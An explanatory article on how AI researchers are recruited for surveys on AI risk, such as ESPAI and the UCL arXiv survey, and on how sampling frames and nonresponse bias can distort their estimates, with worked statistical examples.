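# How AI researchers are recruited for surveys on AI risk: sampling bias and consent

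## Who counts as an AI researcher, and why they are hard to survey

In surveys of AI researchers, people who build or study artificial intelligence estimate how fast the technology will advance and how dangerous it might become. More than a dozen such surveys have appeared since 2009. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Journalists and policymakers often quote the results as what "AI researchers" or "experts" believe. But no complete list of AI researchers exists, so each survey team has had to decide whom to invite, and their choices have differed.

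### Why people cite these surveys, and what the questions are

There are no past cases from which to calculate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, so people ask those who know the technology. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, defends using expert opinion because an objective probability can't be obtained and expert guesses can still help governments set priorities. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, make a more guarded case for the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI. They argue that AI researchers have watched the technology develop and can make educated guesses about it, but that their expertise is in AI research and they may have no particular skill at forecasting.

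Researchers also use surveys to check whether the most prominent voices are typical. Müller and Bostrom (2016) ran the survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* to see how opinion divided, because some people feared that superintelligent machines would arrive within decades while others dismissed the idea as science fiction. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) ran theirs, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, because they thought that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominated the public debate, and they wanted to hear from everyone else.

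Recruitment matters much more when a survey is used to describe what AI researchers as a group think than when it is used to forecast. A small, unusual group can still forecast well, but the sample is the only evidence for a claim about researchers' views in general.

In most surveys on AI risk, respondents estimate a date. ESPAI respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. In many surveys, respondents also estimate the probability of disaster. The median ESPAI respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity.

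Some newer survey questions are about whether to slow AI development. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower speed than the current one. In 2025, Field asked a question, reproduced in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, that offered four positions on when to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board), from never to as fast as possible. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The difference between 35% and more than half is not enough to show a large change in researchers' views, because the questions were worded differently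 and the surveys may have reached different sorts of people.

### The basic terms, with one survey as the example

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, who work at University College London (UCL), makes a good example because they describe their recruitment in detail.

A survey's **target population** is everyone its conclusion is about. Here it was people anywhere in the world who had recently been active in AI research and related fields.

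The **sampling frame** is the list from which a survey team invites people. The UCL team built theirs from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They extracted the names of 165,226 authors from 43,325 articles submitted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four computer science categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and language).

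**Coverage error** arises when the frame leaves out part of the target population. An engineer who worked on AI throughout those four years but posted no paper could not have been invited. A frame can also include people who arguably don't belong. The UCL list included social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who apply it, and 32 respondents said their job did not involve AI at all.

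In a **probability sample**, everyone on the list being sampled (the frame) has a known, non-zero chance of being invited. The UCL team wrote to 99,516 randomly chosen authors, so each person on its list had about a 60% chance. That fits the definition, although O'Donovan and colleagues themselves describe their approach as purposive, convenience sampling. Their label is fair in one respect, because random selection makes the invited authors resemble the list but can't correct for differences between the list and the profession. An open call on social media doesn't ensure even that the people invited resemble a known list, since nobody knows who saw the call.

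**Nonresponse** is the failure of invited people to answer, and the **response rate** is the share who do. Two published response rates are comparable only if both teams counted responses and invitations the same way. The UCL team report a rate of 7.6%, which corresponds to the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it, or 5.3% of those invited, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3%. Grace and colleagues calculated their 15% rate for ESPAI in 2023 after removing addresses that bounced, and would have had about 14% with those included.

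A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer hold different views from the people who don't, which is called **nonresponse bias**. At least one documented refusal had to do with opinion. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 ESPAI survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined after finding that many of the questions took the point of view of people who expect an AI catastrophe. If many sceptics did the same, the results would overstate how worried the field is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of an opposite effect, that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what the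 field can achieve. Dietterich's refusal alone can't show which effect is larger, or whether either is large enough to matter.

### Four populations under one name

Four different groups regularly go by the name of "AI researchers" or "AI experts".

The first group is people who publish at top conferences. AI researchers publish much of their best work at a few yearly conferences with strict peer review, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. For the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from one year of papers at five such conferences and one journal.

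The group of people who post AI papers is much bigger, as the 165,226 names on the UCL list suggest. Some of the difference between the two figures arises because the UCL list covers just over four years of papers and the ESPAI list covers only one.

Technical staff at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train and test the most capable models. Some publish often and others hardly ever.

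AI safety specialists study how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it. They work in universities, non-profit organisations and AI labs. Most conference authors are not safety specialists. Grace and colleagues found that only 7.6% of their respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, and only 10.3% about its effects on society.

Five invented people show how the groups overlap.

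| Person | Top-conference author | Posts AI papers | Frontier-lab staff | Safety specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student with one arXiv paper on crop diseases, which no top conference accepted | No | Yes | No | No |
| Professor who publishes on computer vision at ICML and on arXiv | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer who trains a lab's unreleased models and last published in 2019 | No | No | Yes | No |
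| Lab researcher who posts safety papers on arXiv and presents them at NeurIPS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analyst at a non-profit who writes reports on losing control of AI | No | No | No | Yes |

A survey of conference authors would reach the professor and the lab researcher, and the UCL method would add the doctoral student. Neither method would reach the engineer, who may know more than the other four about what the next model can do, or the analyst, who has probably spent the most time thinking about extinction.

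These differences are hard to see when every group is called "experts". Tech Brew (2025) used the word for the UCL respondents, and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, used it for a separate group of 1,013 people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which surveys the same panel every month, counts economists as experts along with computer scientists and technologists. An economist who has never trained a model can therefore be an AI expert in one survey but not be invited to another.

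The right population to survey depends on the question. Lab staff seem the best people to ask about the next two years of progress, though they also have a financial and career stake in the answer. Safety specialists know the arguments about catastrophe best, but many of them chose the work because they were already worried, so treating their worry as independent evidence of danger would be circular. Conference authors are a compromise. They have passed a test of competence, and their names are public. Survey teams probably choose them at least as much because their names are public as because they are competent.

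### Why they are hard to reach

Survey teams can often find doctors or lawyers through a register of licensed practitioners, but AI researchers aren't licensed. O'Donovan and colleagues say they had no ready-made list to sample from, and other teams have had the same problem. For a survey published in 2025, Bao and colleagues built their list from Web of Science, an index of academic articles, and wrote only to each article's corresponding author. In practice, an AI researcher is whoever has a paper in the database the survey team chose. Language narrows the group further. The UCL questionnaire was available only in English and went to people who had published in English, and 8% of those who named a country of work named China.

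Even a good list of researchers goes out of date, because people finish degrees and change employers, and the email address printed on a paper may stop working when its author leaves. For ESPAI in 2023, Grace and colleagues found addresses for 92% of the names on their list, but 8% of those addresses failed, even though the papers had been published only the year before. About 15% of the researchers on the list therefore could not be reached to ask whether they would take part.

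Researchers also receive repeated survey invitations. In 2022 the ESPAI team split the addresses it had collected equally with another survey team, so that no author was assigned to both. Survey teams usually have no such arrangement. Someone with a paper at NeurIPS in 2022 and a copy on arXiv could have received the ESPAI invitation in October 2023 and the UCL invitation the following June, each with its own reminders. This probably tires people, but we can't tell from response rates alone how much nonresponse comes from fatigue.

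Frontier-lab staff are the hardest to reach. A sampling frame built from papers misses those who publish little, and employers may restrict what the rest can disclose. The UCL team chose arXiv partly because researchers in companies like to use it, but 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and only 23% came from industry and the public sector combined. Nobody can say whether 23% is too low, because there is no register of AI researchers to compare it with. O'Donovan and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI research moves into companies with an interest in secrecy.

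Some lab staff are willing to speak, however. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. The statement is strong evidence that concern exists inside the labs, but it can't show how common that concern is, because a petition records only the people who agreed and not how many saw it and chose not to sign.

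### The main surveys, 2009 to 2026

Each year is when the survey took place, unless the entry gives a year of publication. The last entry is a petition, included because it has the largest count of frontier-lab staff.

- **2009:** Baum and colleagues; attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence; 21 respondents
- **2011:** Sandberg and Bostrom; attendees of a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford; 35
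- **2012–13:** Müller and Bostrom; attendees of two conferences, members of a Greek AI association and highly cited AI authors; 170
- **2016:** ESPAI; authors at NeurIPS and ICML; 352
- **2019:** Zhang and colleagues; authors at NeurIPS and ICML; 524
- **2022:** ESPAI; authors at NeurIPS and ICML; 738
- **2022:** NLP Community Metasurvey; authors at computational linguistics conferences; 327
- **2022:** Karger and colleagues; specialists in AI, nuclear, biological and general existential risk; 74, plus 88 forecasters with strong track records
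- **2023:** Generation Lab; computer science professors; 216
- **2023:** ESPAI; authors at five conferences and in one journal; 2,778
- **2024:** UCL; authors of AI papers on arXiv; 4,260
- **Published 2025:** AAAI; members of the association; 475
- **Published 2025:** Pew Research Center; "AI experts"; 1,013
- **Published 2025:** Bao and colleagues; corresponding authors of AI articles in Web of Science; 2,352
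- **2026:** *Pacing the Frontier*; employees of frontier AI companies; 1,171 signatures

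## How unequal participation distorts an estimate: the arithmetic

Imagine a field of 1,000 AI researchers, 400 of whom are worried that AI will cause a catastrophe. A survey team has a complete list and invites everyone on it. The response rate is 15% among the worried researchers and 10% among the rest. Each group therefore gives 60 answers, and the team reports that half the field is worried, when the true figure is 40%. Everyone who responded answered honestly, so the whole error comes from the difference in response rates.

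These numbers and those in the other worked examples below are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any voluntary survey.

### Bias as a covariance

A person's **response propensity** is the chance that they end up among the respondents. Someone with a propensity of 0.15 is 1.5 times as likely to be a respondent as someone with a propensity of 0.10. The average opinion among respondents is therefore a weighted average in which each person counts in proportion to their propensity.

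To calculate it, score each worried researcher 1 and everyone else 0, so that the average score is the share who are worried. Multiplying each person's score by their propensity and averaging over the whole field gives 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. The mean propensity is 0.12, and 0.06 ÷ 0.12 = 0.5, which is the 50% that the team reported. Subtracting the true average and rearranging gives the standard formula for the bias, which Bethlehem (2012), in *Using response probabilities for assessing representativity*, sets out for Statistics Netherlands:

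bias = covariance of response propensity and opinion ÷ mean response propensity

The covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average of their products minus the product of their averages, here 0.06 − (0.12 × 0.4) = 0.012. Dividing by 0.12 gives a bias of 0.10, or ten percentage points.

The bias disappears if everyone has the same propensity, or if propensities vary widely but are uncorrelated with the opinion in question. Bethlehem adds that the bias grows as the mean propensity falls, but this holds only if the covariance stays the same. If the two propensities in the example fell by half, to 7.5% and 5%, the covariance would also halve and the survey estimate would still be 50%.

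The formula also covers web surveys that anyone can fill in. Bethlehem's example is a Dutch survey that about 170,000 people completed in 2006. They made up only 1.3% of the country's adults, whereas about 60% of the people sampled for Statistics Netherlands' own surveys respond. The largest bias the formula allows is more than ten times as large at 1.3% as at 60%.

### The selection ratio

For yes-or-no questions there is a simpler version, which uses odds: the number of people on one side divided by the number on the other. The true odds of being worried in the example are 400 to 600, or 0.67. The **selection ratio** is how many times likelier one group is to respond than the other, here 15% ÷ 10% = 1.5. Then:

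observed odds = true odds × selection ratio

Multiplying the true odds of 0.67 by the response-rate ratio of 1.5 gives odds of 1, or a share of 50% instead of the true 40%. The overall response rate does not affect this result. The estimate would also have been 50% if 60% of the worried researchers and 40% of the others had answered.

| True share worried | Survey shows, at a selection ratio of 1.5 | At 2 | At 3 |
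|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 27% | 33% | 43% |
| 40% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 60% | 69% | 75% | 82% |

Modest differences compound because selection ratios multiply across the stages of recruitment. If worried researchers are 1.2 times as likely as others to open the invitation and, having opened it, 1.25 times as likely to finish the questionnaire, the overall ratio is 1.5. A contact list that leaves out a larger share of one group than of the other adds another ratio to the product.

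The formula is also useful for comparing two surveys. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% of respondents preferred slower AI progress, while a majority in the survey that Sandle reported favored slowing or stopping it. Even if the questions had been identical and nobody had changed their mind, the results could have differed this much if the second survey's selection ratio had been about 1.9 times the first's. This calculation doesn't show that the selection ratios did differ, but a difference of that size is plausible when two teams recruit in different ways.

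### Why a bigger sample does not help

The usual margin of error shrinks as the number of respondents grows, so a survey with thousands of answers looks precise. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed how misleading this can be with an identity for the error of any sample average:

error = correlation between responding and opinion × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation of opinion

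Here f is the share of the population that answered. The identity is exact because it only rewrites the difference between the sample average and the population average. In the example, f is 0.12, so the square root is 2.71. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no opinion that 40% hold is 0.49. An error of 0.10 then requires a correlation of only 0.075, which most social scientists would regard as negligible.

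The number of respondents enters the identity only through f. Meng used the identity to derive an effective sample size, which *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) defines as the size of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. For large populations, it is at most f ÷ (1 − f), divided by the square of the correlation. If 14% of a population responds, roughly the 2023 ESPAI response rate, and the correlation is 0.05, the effective sample size is at most about 0.163 × 400, or 65.

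The 14% who responded could be 2,800 people out of 20,000 or 28,000 out of 200,000. If 40% of the population is worried, either survey will show about 46%. The conventional margin of error would be about 2 points for the smaller survey and about 0.6 for the larger, so neither range would include the true figure. Hearing from a bigger share of the same population would reduce the error, provided the correlation stays the same. At a 50% response rate, the effective sample size would be 400.

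Survey estimates of vote share can be checked against the election result. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) applied the identity to unweighted responses from a survey of 60,000 American adults around the 2024 presidential election. The 4,222 respondents in Texas gave an estimate of Donald Trump's vote share that was as accurate as one from a random sample of 19 people. In Wyoming, the estimate from 88 respondents was as accurate as one from a random sample of 17.

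A given imbalance produces a smaller correlation when the response rate is lower, so the average correlation of only about 0.004 behind those figures does not make a correlation of 0.05 among AI researchers unrealistic. A selection ratio of 1.5 gives a correlation of 0.075 when 12% of people respond and 0.007 when 0.12% do, and the survey is ten points off in both cases. Selection ratios are therefore easier to compare between surveys than correlations.

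The correlation can't be estimated from the sample, since everyone in it responded. Chooi could calculate it only after the votes were counted, and there will be no equivalent count of AI researchers' views on risk. Some survey reports include an effective sample size, but it is usually a different quantity. According to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), the usual version accounts for the precision lost when respondents carry unequal weights, but not for any remaining selection bias.

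*Big data, big problems* (2021), a defence of a very large COVID-19 survey, objects that the correlation in Meng's framework ignores every source of error other than sampling bias and doesn't show whether a survey can track trends. The point about trends matters for ESPAI, which has asked some of the same questions in several different years. If the share of worried researchers rises from 40% to 50% while the selection ratio stays at 1.5, the survey will show a rise from 50% to 60%, overstating both levels but measuring the change correctly. This works only if the ratio stays constant, and a burst of publicity about AI risk or a new way of recruiting could easily change it.

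### The worst case

Calculating the size of the error from Meng's identity requires a figure for the correlation. The economist Charles Manski instead asks what we can conclude from a survey if we know nothing about the people who did not answer.

Suppose that 15% of the people invited respond, and 40% of those who respond are worried. Worried respondents make up 0.15 × 0.40 = 6% of everyone invited. If none of the nonrespondents are worried, the true share of all invitees who are worried is 6%. If all of the nonrespondents are worried, it is 6% + 85% = 91%. The gap between the two bounds always equals the nonresponse rate, however many people the team invites.

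Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, recalculated the margin of error for a New York Times/Siena College poll of 1,532 registered voters, in which about 1.4% of the people called had responded. The conventional method gave Trump 54.4% of the two-party vote, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the nonrespondents, the estimate was 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

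An old objection is that such bounds are too wide to be useful. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, a study of nonresponse in the 1980 General Social Survey, calls them meaningless for all but the smallest nonresponse rates. Both extremes in the example do require implausible differences in response rates. For the true share to be 6%, every worried researcher must have answered but fewer than one in ten of the others, a selection ratio of more than 10. For it to be 91%, the unworried must have been about 15 times as likely to answer as the worried.

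The bounds are still a useful starting point, because anyone who wants a narrower range has to name the assumption that narrows it. Dominitz and Manski show how to do this by limiting how far nonrespondents can differ from respondents. If the two groups differ by at most 10 percentage points, the range in the AI example shrinks to between 31.5% and 48.5%. Assuming instead that the selection ratio lies between one half and 2 gives a range of 25% to 57%. A conventional margin of error also rests on an assumption, which is that the difference between respondents and nonrespondents is zero.

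### A low response rate is not proof of bias

A low response rate leaves room for a large bias, but the size of the bias depends on who did not respond. Critics of a survey often cite only its response rate.

In the example of 1,000 researchers, the response rate was 12% and the reported share of worried researchers was 50%. If a reminder raises participation by 5 points in both groups, the response rate rises to 17% and the reported share falls to 47%, which is closer to the truth. If the reminder appeals mostly to worried researchers, so that 25% of them and 12% of the others answer, the response rate is again about 17% but the reported share rises to 58%. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, acknowledge that extraordinary efforts to persuade reluctant people to take part may increase the bias of some estimates.

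The sample in the election survey was heavily biased for one candidate's vote and barely biased for the other's. Among all respondents, Chooi found a clear shortage of Trump voters but practically no correlation between responding and voting for Kamala Harris. The quality of a sample therefore has to be judged separately for each question. A survey of AI researchers might likewise measure their expected date for human-level AI well and their fear of extinction badly.

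Ordinary election polls also do better than their response rates suggest. Response rates to telephone polls like those of the Pew Research Center fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2016. But in polls from 1998 to 2014, the actual error was about twice what the reported margins implied, according to research summarised in the blog post *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026). Doubling the error is equivalent to losing three quarters of the sample, which is a serious loss but far smaller than the one in Texas. Pollsters can adjust their samples using census figures and past election results, but surveys of AI researchers have much less information for such adjustments.

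The survey methodologist Robert Groves and his colleagues argue that bias arises when whatever leads people to take part in a survey is also related to what it measures (Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues, 2009, *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error*). In several experiments, Groves's team gave different people different descriptions of a survey's topic, and only one experiment showed a significant effect. Topic-driven bias therefore does occur, but not always, even when researchers try to produce it.

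### Means, medians and shares

The same imbalance can distort one summary of the answers and leave another unchanged. Suppose 1,000 researchers estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction: 300 say 1%, 400 say 5%, 200 say 10% and 100 say 50%. Those who say at least 10% are more likely to respond than the rest.

| Summary | Whole field | Respondents, at a selection ratio of 1.5 | At 3 |
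|---|---|---|---|
| Share saying 10% or more | 30% | 39% | 56% |
| Mean | 9.3% | 11.1% | 14.6% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Unequal participation changes both the share and the mean, and the mean is especially sensitive to extreme answers. If the 100 researchers who say 50% were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the mean would rise from 9.3% to 13%.

The median behaves differently because people tend to give round numbers. So many researchers answer 5% that the median stays there until the selection ratio passes about 2.3, then jumps to 10%. A stable median is therefore some reassurance about moderate bias, but the sample may still be close to the point where the median jumps. Meng's identity can't be used here because it applies to averages, including shares, and Meng describes extending it to other summaries as an open problem.

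### How opinion affects who takes part

Interest in the topic is the most obvious route. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* describes a theory that people decide whether to answer by weighing the features of a request that stand out to them. If the topic stands out, people who care about it will answer more often. In the experiment by Groves's team that did find an effect, contributors to the World Wildlife Fund received a questionnaire presented as being about either birdwatching or the design of indoor shopping malls. Those who answered the birdwatching version were much more likely to say they had watched birds in the past year than those who answered the mall version. A $2 payment weakened this effect, presumably because it gave people with no interest in birds a reason to reply. However, the birdwatching version had a large picture of a bird on its cover,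 and Tourangeau and colleagues suggest that this may also have helped people remember watching birds. If so, not all of the difference came from who answered.

AI researchers who worry about catastrophe are probably more likely to answer a survey on AI risk because the topic interests them. Researchers who are irritated by the subject and want their disagreement counted may also be more likely to answer. An invitation that mentions only "the future of AI" should attract fewer people from both groups than one that mentions extinction.

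Trust in the sponsor can bias a sample in the same direction. *Support for the Survey Sponsor and Nonresponse Bias* reports an experiment on people whose support for the March of Dimes, an American health charity, was already known. Some received a survey in the charity's name and others the same survey in the name of the University of Michigan. Supporters were overrepresented in both samples, but the university got more replies, and its sample was less biased on questions related to support for the charity. By analogy, a university might get a more balanced response from AI researchers than an AI company or an organisation known for warning about AI. Thomas Dietterich turned ESPAI down because of its questions, so wording can also reduce trust in a survey.

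Tourangeau and colleagues found much weaker effects in an experiment. They invited 3,000 people to a survey in the name of a fictitious group of gun owners, a group for victims of gun violence, or a neutral research centre. The sponsor made little difference to who responded, but people who thought they were answering gun owners expressed less support for gun control than they had a few weeks before. The participants had all joined online panels and had just completed another survey, so they were probably less choosy about invitations than a professor who receives an unsolicited one. The experiment still shows that a sponsor can change people's answers even when it barely affects who responds, and correcting for nonresponse would not remove that error.

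Lack of free time keeps many people from answering, but it biases a result only if busy people hold different opinions. They might, because the researchers with the least time may be the ones running large projects at frontier labs, who see the newest models first and have the most invested in them. If doctoral students are more likely to answer and their level of worry differs from that of other researchers, the estimate will shift toward their views, even if nobody's opinion about AI affected their decision to take part.

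Fear of an employer is likely to matter most at the labs, and it can reverse the direction of the bias. A worried engineer has more to lose from a leaked answer than a colleague who agrees with the company's public position. Suppose that universities employ 8,000 researchers and labs employ 2,000, and that 40% of each group are worried. In the universities, 15% of the worried researchers respond, as do 10% of the others. In the labs, the response rates are 3% and 6%. The survey will then find that 50% of academics and 25% of lab staff are worried. A reader who compares these figures will conclude that lab staff are half as likely as academics to be worried, although the true share is the same in both groups.

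## Emailing published authors: the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The usual way to survey AI researchers is to collect the names of people who have published AI papers, find their email addresses and write to them. The ESPAI team does this and has published a detailed account of its recruitment, along with several checks on who responded. Readers can use these to estimate how unequal participation could be without substantially changing the survey's most quoted result, which is researchers' median estimate of a 5% probability that advanced AI will lead to something as bad as human extinction.

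### Recruitment in 2023, step by step

In 2016 and 2022, Grace and colleagues recruited researchers who had published at two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added a third, ICLR, along with two conferences that cover a wider range of AI topics (AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Anyone with a 2022 paper at one of these six venues was eligible, whatever their seniority or share of the work. The team looked for email addresses in those papers, in other AI papers and elsewhere, and found 20,066.

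Adding venues could have changed the results even if nobody's opinion had changed. To check, the team compared authors from the two original conferences with authors who had published only at the new venues. The two groups' forecasts of when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people were about three months apart. Their forecasts for the automation of every job differed by about six years, which is still small for a forecast as distant as 2116.

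Grace and colleagues sent an announcement in early October 2023, a few days before the invitations. They invited questions and discussed concerns with the researchers who wrote back. They then tested the effect of payment by offering $50, or an equal donation to charity, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered the money to everyone, including those first asked to answer for free.

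Most invitations went out on 15 October, and reminders followed on the 17th, 20th, 22nd and 23rd. The survey closed on the 24th, so most people had nine days to respond. Each email contained a private link, which kept the survey from spreading to people outside the list.

The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people's opinions about risk would not affect whether they took part. But recipients could easily have guessed that the survey covered risk, because the email named some of the team and their affiliations and linked to earlier rounds of the survey, which had received a lot of press coverage.

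The median respondent needed about 16 minutes, so $50 is roughly $190 an hour. The payment should have attracted people with no interest in the subject, much as $2 did in the birdwatching experiment. It probably worked less well in countries where the payment company could not pay individuals and respondents could only direct the money to charity.

Each respondent received a random selection of the questions. For example, each estimated dates for four of the 39 tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Everyone was asked about the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity, and divided 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also received one of three versions of a more direct question about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Only 655 people, about a quarter of respondents, answered the version about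 the next 100 years, because the software didn't show it to the rest. Random assignment makes the results for each version less precise, but it doesn't bias them.

### Response rates, 2016 to 2024

| Round | Venues | Invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML (a random half of authors) | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
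| 2023 | Six venues | 20,066, of which 18,459 arrived | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | Top AI venues | Tens of thousands | 1,580 | Probably below 8% |

The 2016 figures come from the team's first paper, published in 2018. The number invited in 2022 is calculated from the response rate.

AI Impacts has published the results of the 2024 round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. That can't be right, since the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. The response rate in the table is an estimate. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, that the 2024 survey went to tens of thousands of people. If that means at least 20,000, at most 7.9% responded, about half the rate of the year before.

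Response rates have fallen in every round. The checks described below come almost entirely from 2023, so they don't establish that the sample recruited a year later, with half the response rate, is representative.

Two other teams have emailed authors from similar lists. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 (20%) took part. In 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues sent 10,550 invitations to a survey about AI consciousness, published as *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). Of these, 9,407 arrived, and 582 people (6% of recipients) responded. Response rates among published authors have thus ranged from 6% to 21%, even with similar lists.

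Reminders explain part of the variation. In 2022, only 8% to 9% of the people contacted responded to the first ESPAI invitations, and repeated reminders raised this to about 17%. About half of that sample therefore did not respond to the first email. This is useful if these late respondents resemble the people who never answered, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Who responded, and who stopped partway

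After the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and searched public sources for information about each person. They used the respondents' answers to compare opinions between groups.

| Group | Participation, relative to the base rate | Opinions of those who responded |
|---|---|---|
| Works in industry | 61% | Same 5% median for an extremely bad outcome as academics |
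| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents |
| People in Asia | 84% | Median of 10% for extinction or similar among those who did their undergraduate degree in Asia, against 5% for Europe and North America |

The published versions differ slightly on what the first two percentages mean. In the preprint, women responded at 66% of the base rate. In the journal article, they were 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, which would put their response rate at about 70% of the base rate. This difference is too small to matter here. Chance matters more, because only about one person in ten was a woman, so the figure rests on a few dozen people in each sample.

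None of these gaps could have changed the overall results much. If women make up 10% of authors and respond at 66% of the base rate, they make up 6.6% of respondents. Even if men's and women's answers to a question differed by 20 percentage points, correcting the imbalance would change the total by only 0.7 points. The shortage of people from Asia matters more because their opinions differ more, but it makes the survey understate concern. Researchers who studied in Asia also expect human-level AI about 11 years sooner than others do.

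The results by seniority are less reassuring than those by citation count. The team conclude that seniority has little effect, which is fair for most of their measures. But among respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their field, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, so that group's median is below the widely quoted 5%.

A more basic limit is that the comparison cannot show whether researchers who worry about extinction were more likely to respond. It covers gender, region, career stage and type of employer because those are visible on a web page, but two professors of the same age, in the same country and with the same number of citations can disagree completely about extinction.

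Respondents can also distort a result by leaving partway through. In 2023, 2,650 of the 2,778 respondents (95%) finished, and people answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. In AI Impacts' reply, Grace considers the worst case, in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people in the sample and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the last extinction question. The median answer would still be 5%.

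She also argues that if many people had refused the survey because they expected questions about extinction, many others would have quit on reaching them. The $50 payment weakens this argument, because it gives people who dislike the questions a reason to finish once they have spent ten minutes on them. People who dislike the whole project can delete the email before they have spent any time on the survey.

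Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49% among everyone who opened the survey. It is very unlikely that all 492 left for that reason, but Thomas Dietterich refused for a similar one.

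Dropping out was far more common in 2022, when only 73% finished. The share of respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. We would expect roughly this drop if unworried people had quit the earlier survey but stayed for the later one. But the answers to the direct extinction questions are evidence against this explanation. Those questions came at the end, where dropouts should have had the largest effect, yet the average answer to the general version only rose from 15.7% to 16.2%.

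### The critics' objections and Grace's replies

Some critics object that a 15% response rate is too low. Grace replies that it is normal or better for a survey of this kind. She cites an analysis of 199 online surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Grace and colleagues also mention a survey of life scientists with a rate of 15.7%. These comparisons answer the criticism that the team recruited poorly, but they don't show that the sample is unbiased, because other surveys with the same response rate could be biased too. The analysis of online surveys also dates from 2003, when people received fewer requests of this kind.

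The survey's sponsor could also bias the sample. AI Impacts has ties to people and organisations concerned with AI safety, and the 2023 survey received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on reducing risks from AI. Researchers who share those concerns might be more likely to respond than those who find them silly.

Grace has some evidence on this from 2022, when she sent invitations with different logos and listed affiliations. The logos included those of Oxford University, its Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Some invitations had no logo. Every combination of logos produced a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. The listed affiliations made more difference, but in no sensible pattern, which Grace put down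 to chance. Invitations listing Oxford alone did especially well, while those listing Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly.

She acknowledges the weaknesses of this test. Because she was trying to raise the response rate, she changed other parts of the email at the same time and sent more of whichever version seemed to be working. She doesn't discuss the possibility that a MIRI logo could have attracted as many worried researchers as it put off sceptics, leaving the response rate unchanged. Detecting this would require comparing the answers people gave under each logo, but AI Impacts reports only how many responded.

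Her argument from history is better. In 2016, few AI researchers had heard of AI Impacts, yet the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as in 2022 and 2023. If respondents had given that figure because they recognized the sponsor, it should have risen as the sponsor became better known. Recognition also seems to be rare, since only four respondents in 2024 mentioned her by name in their written comments.

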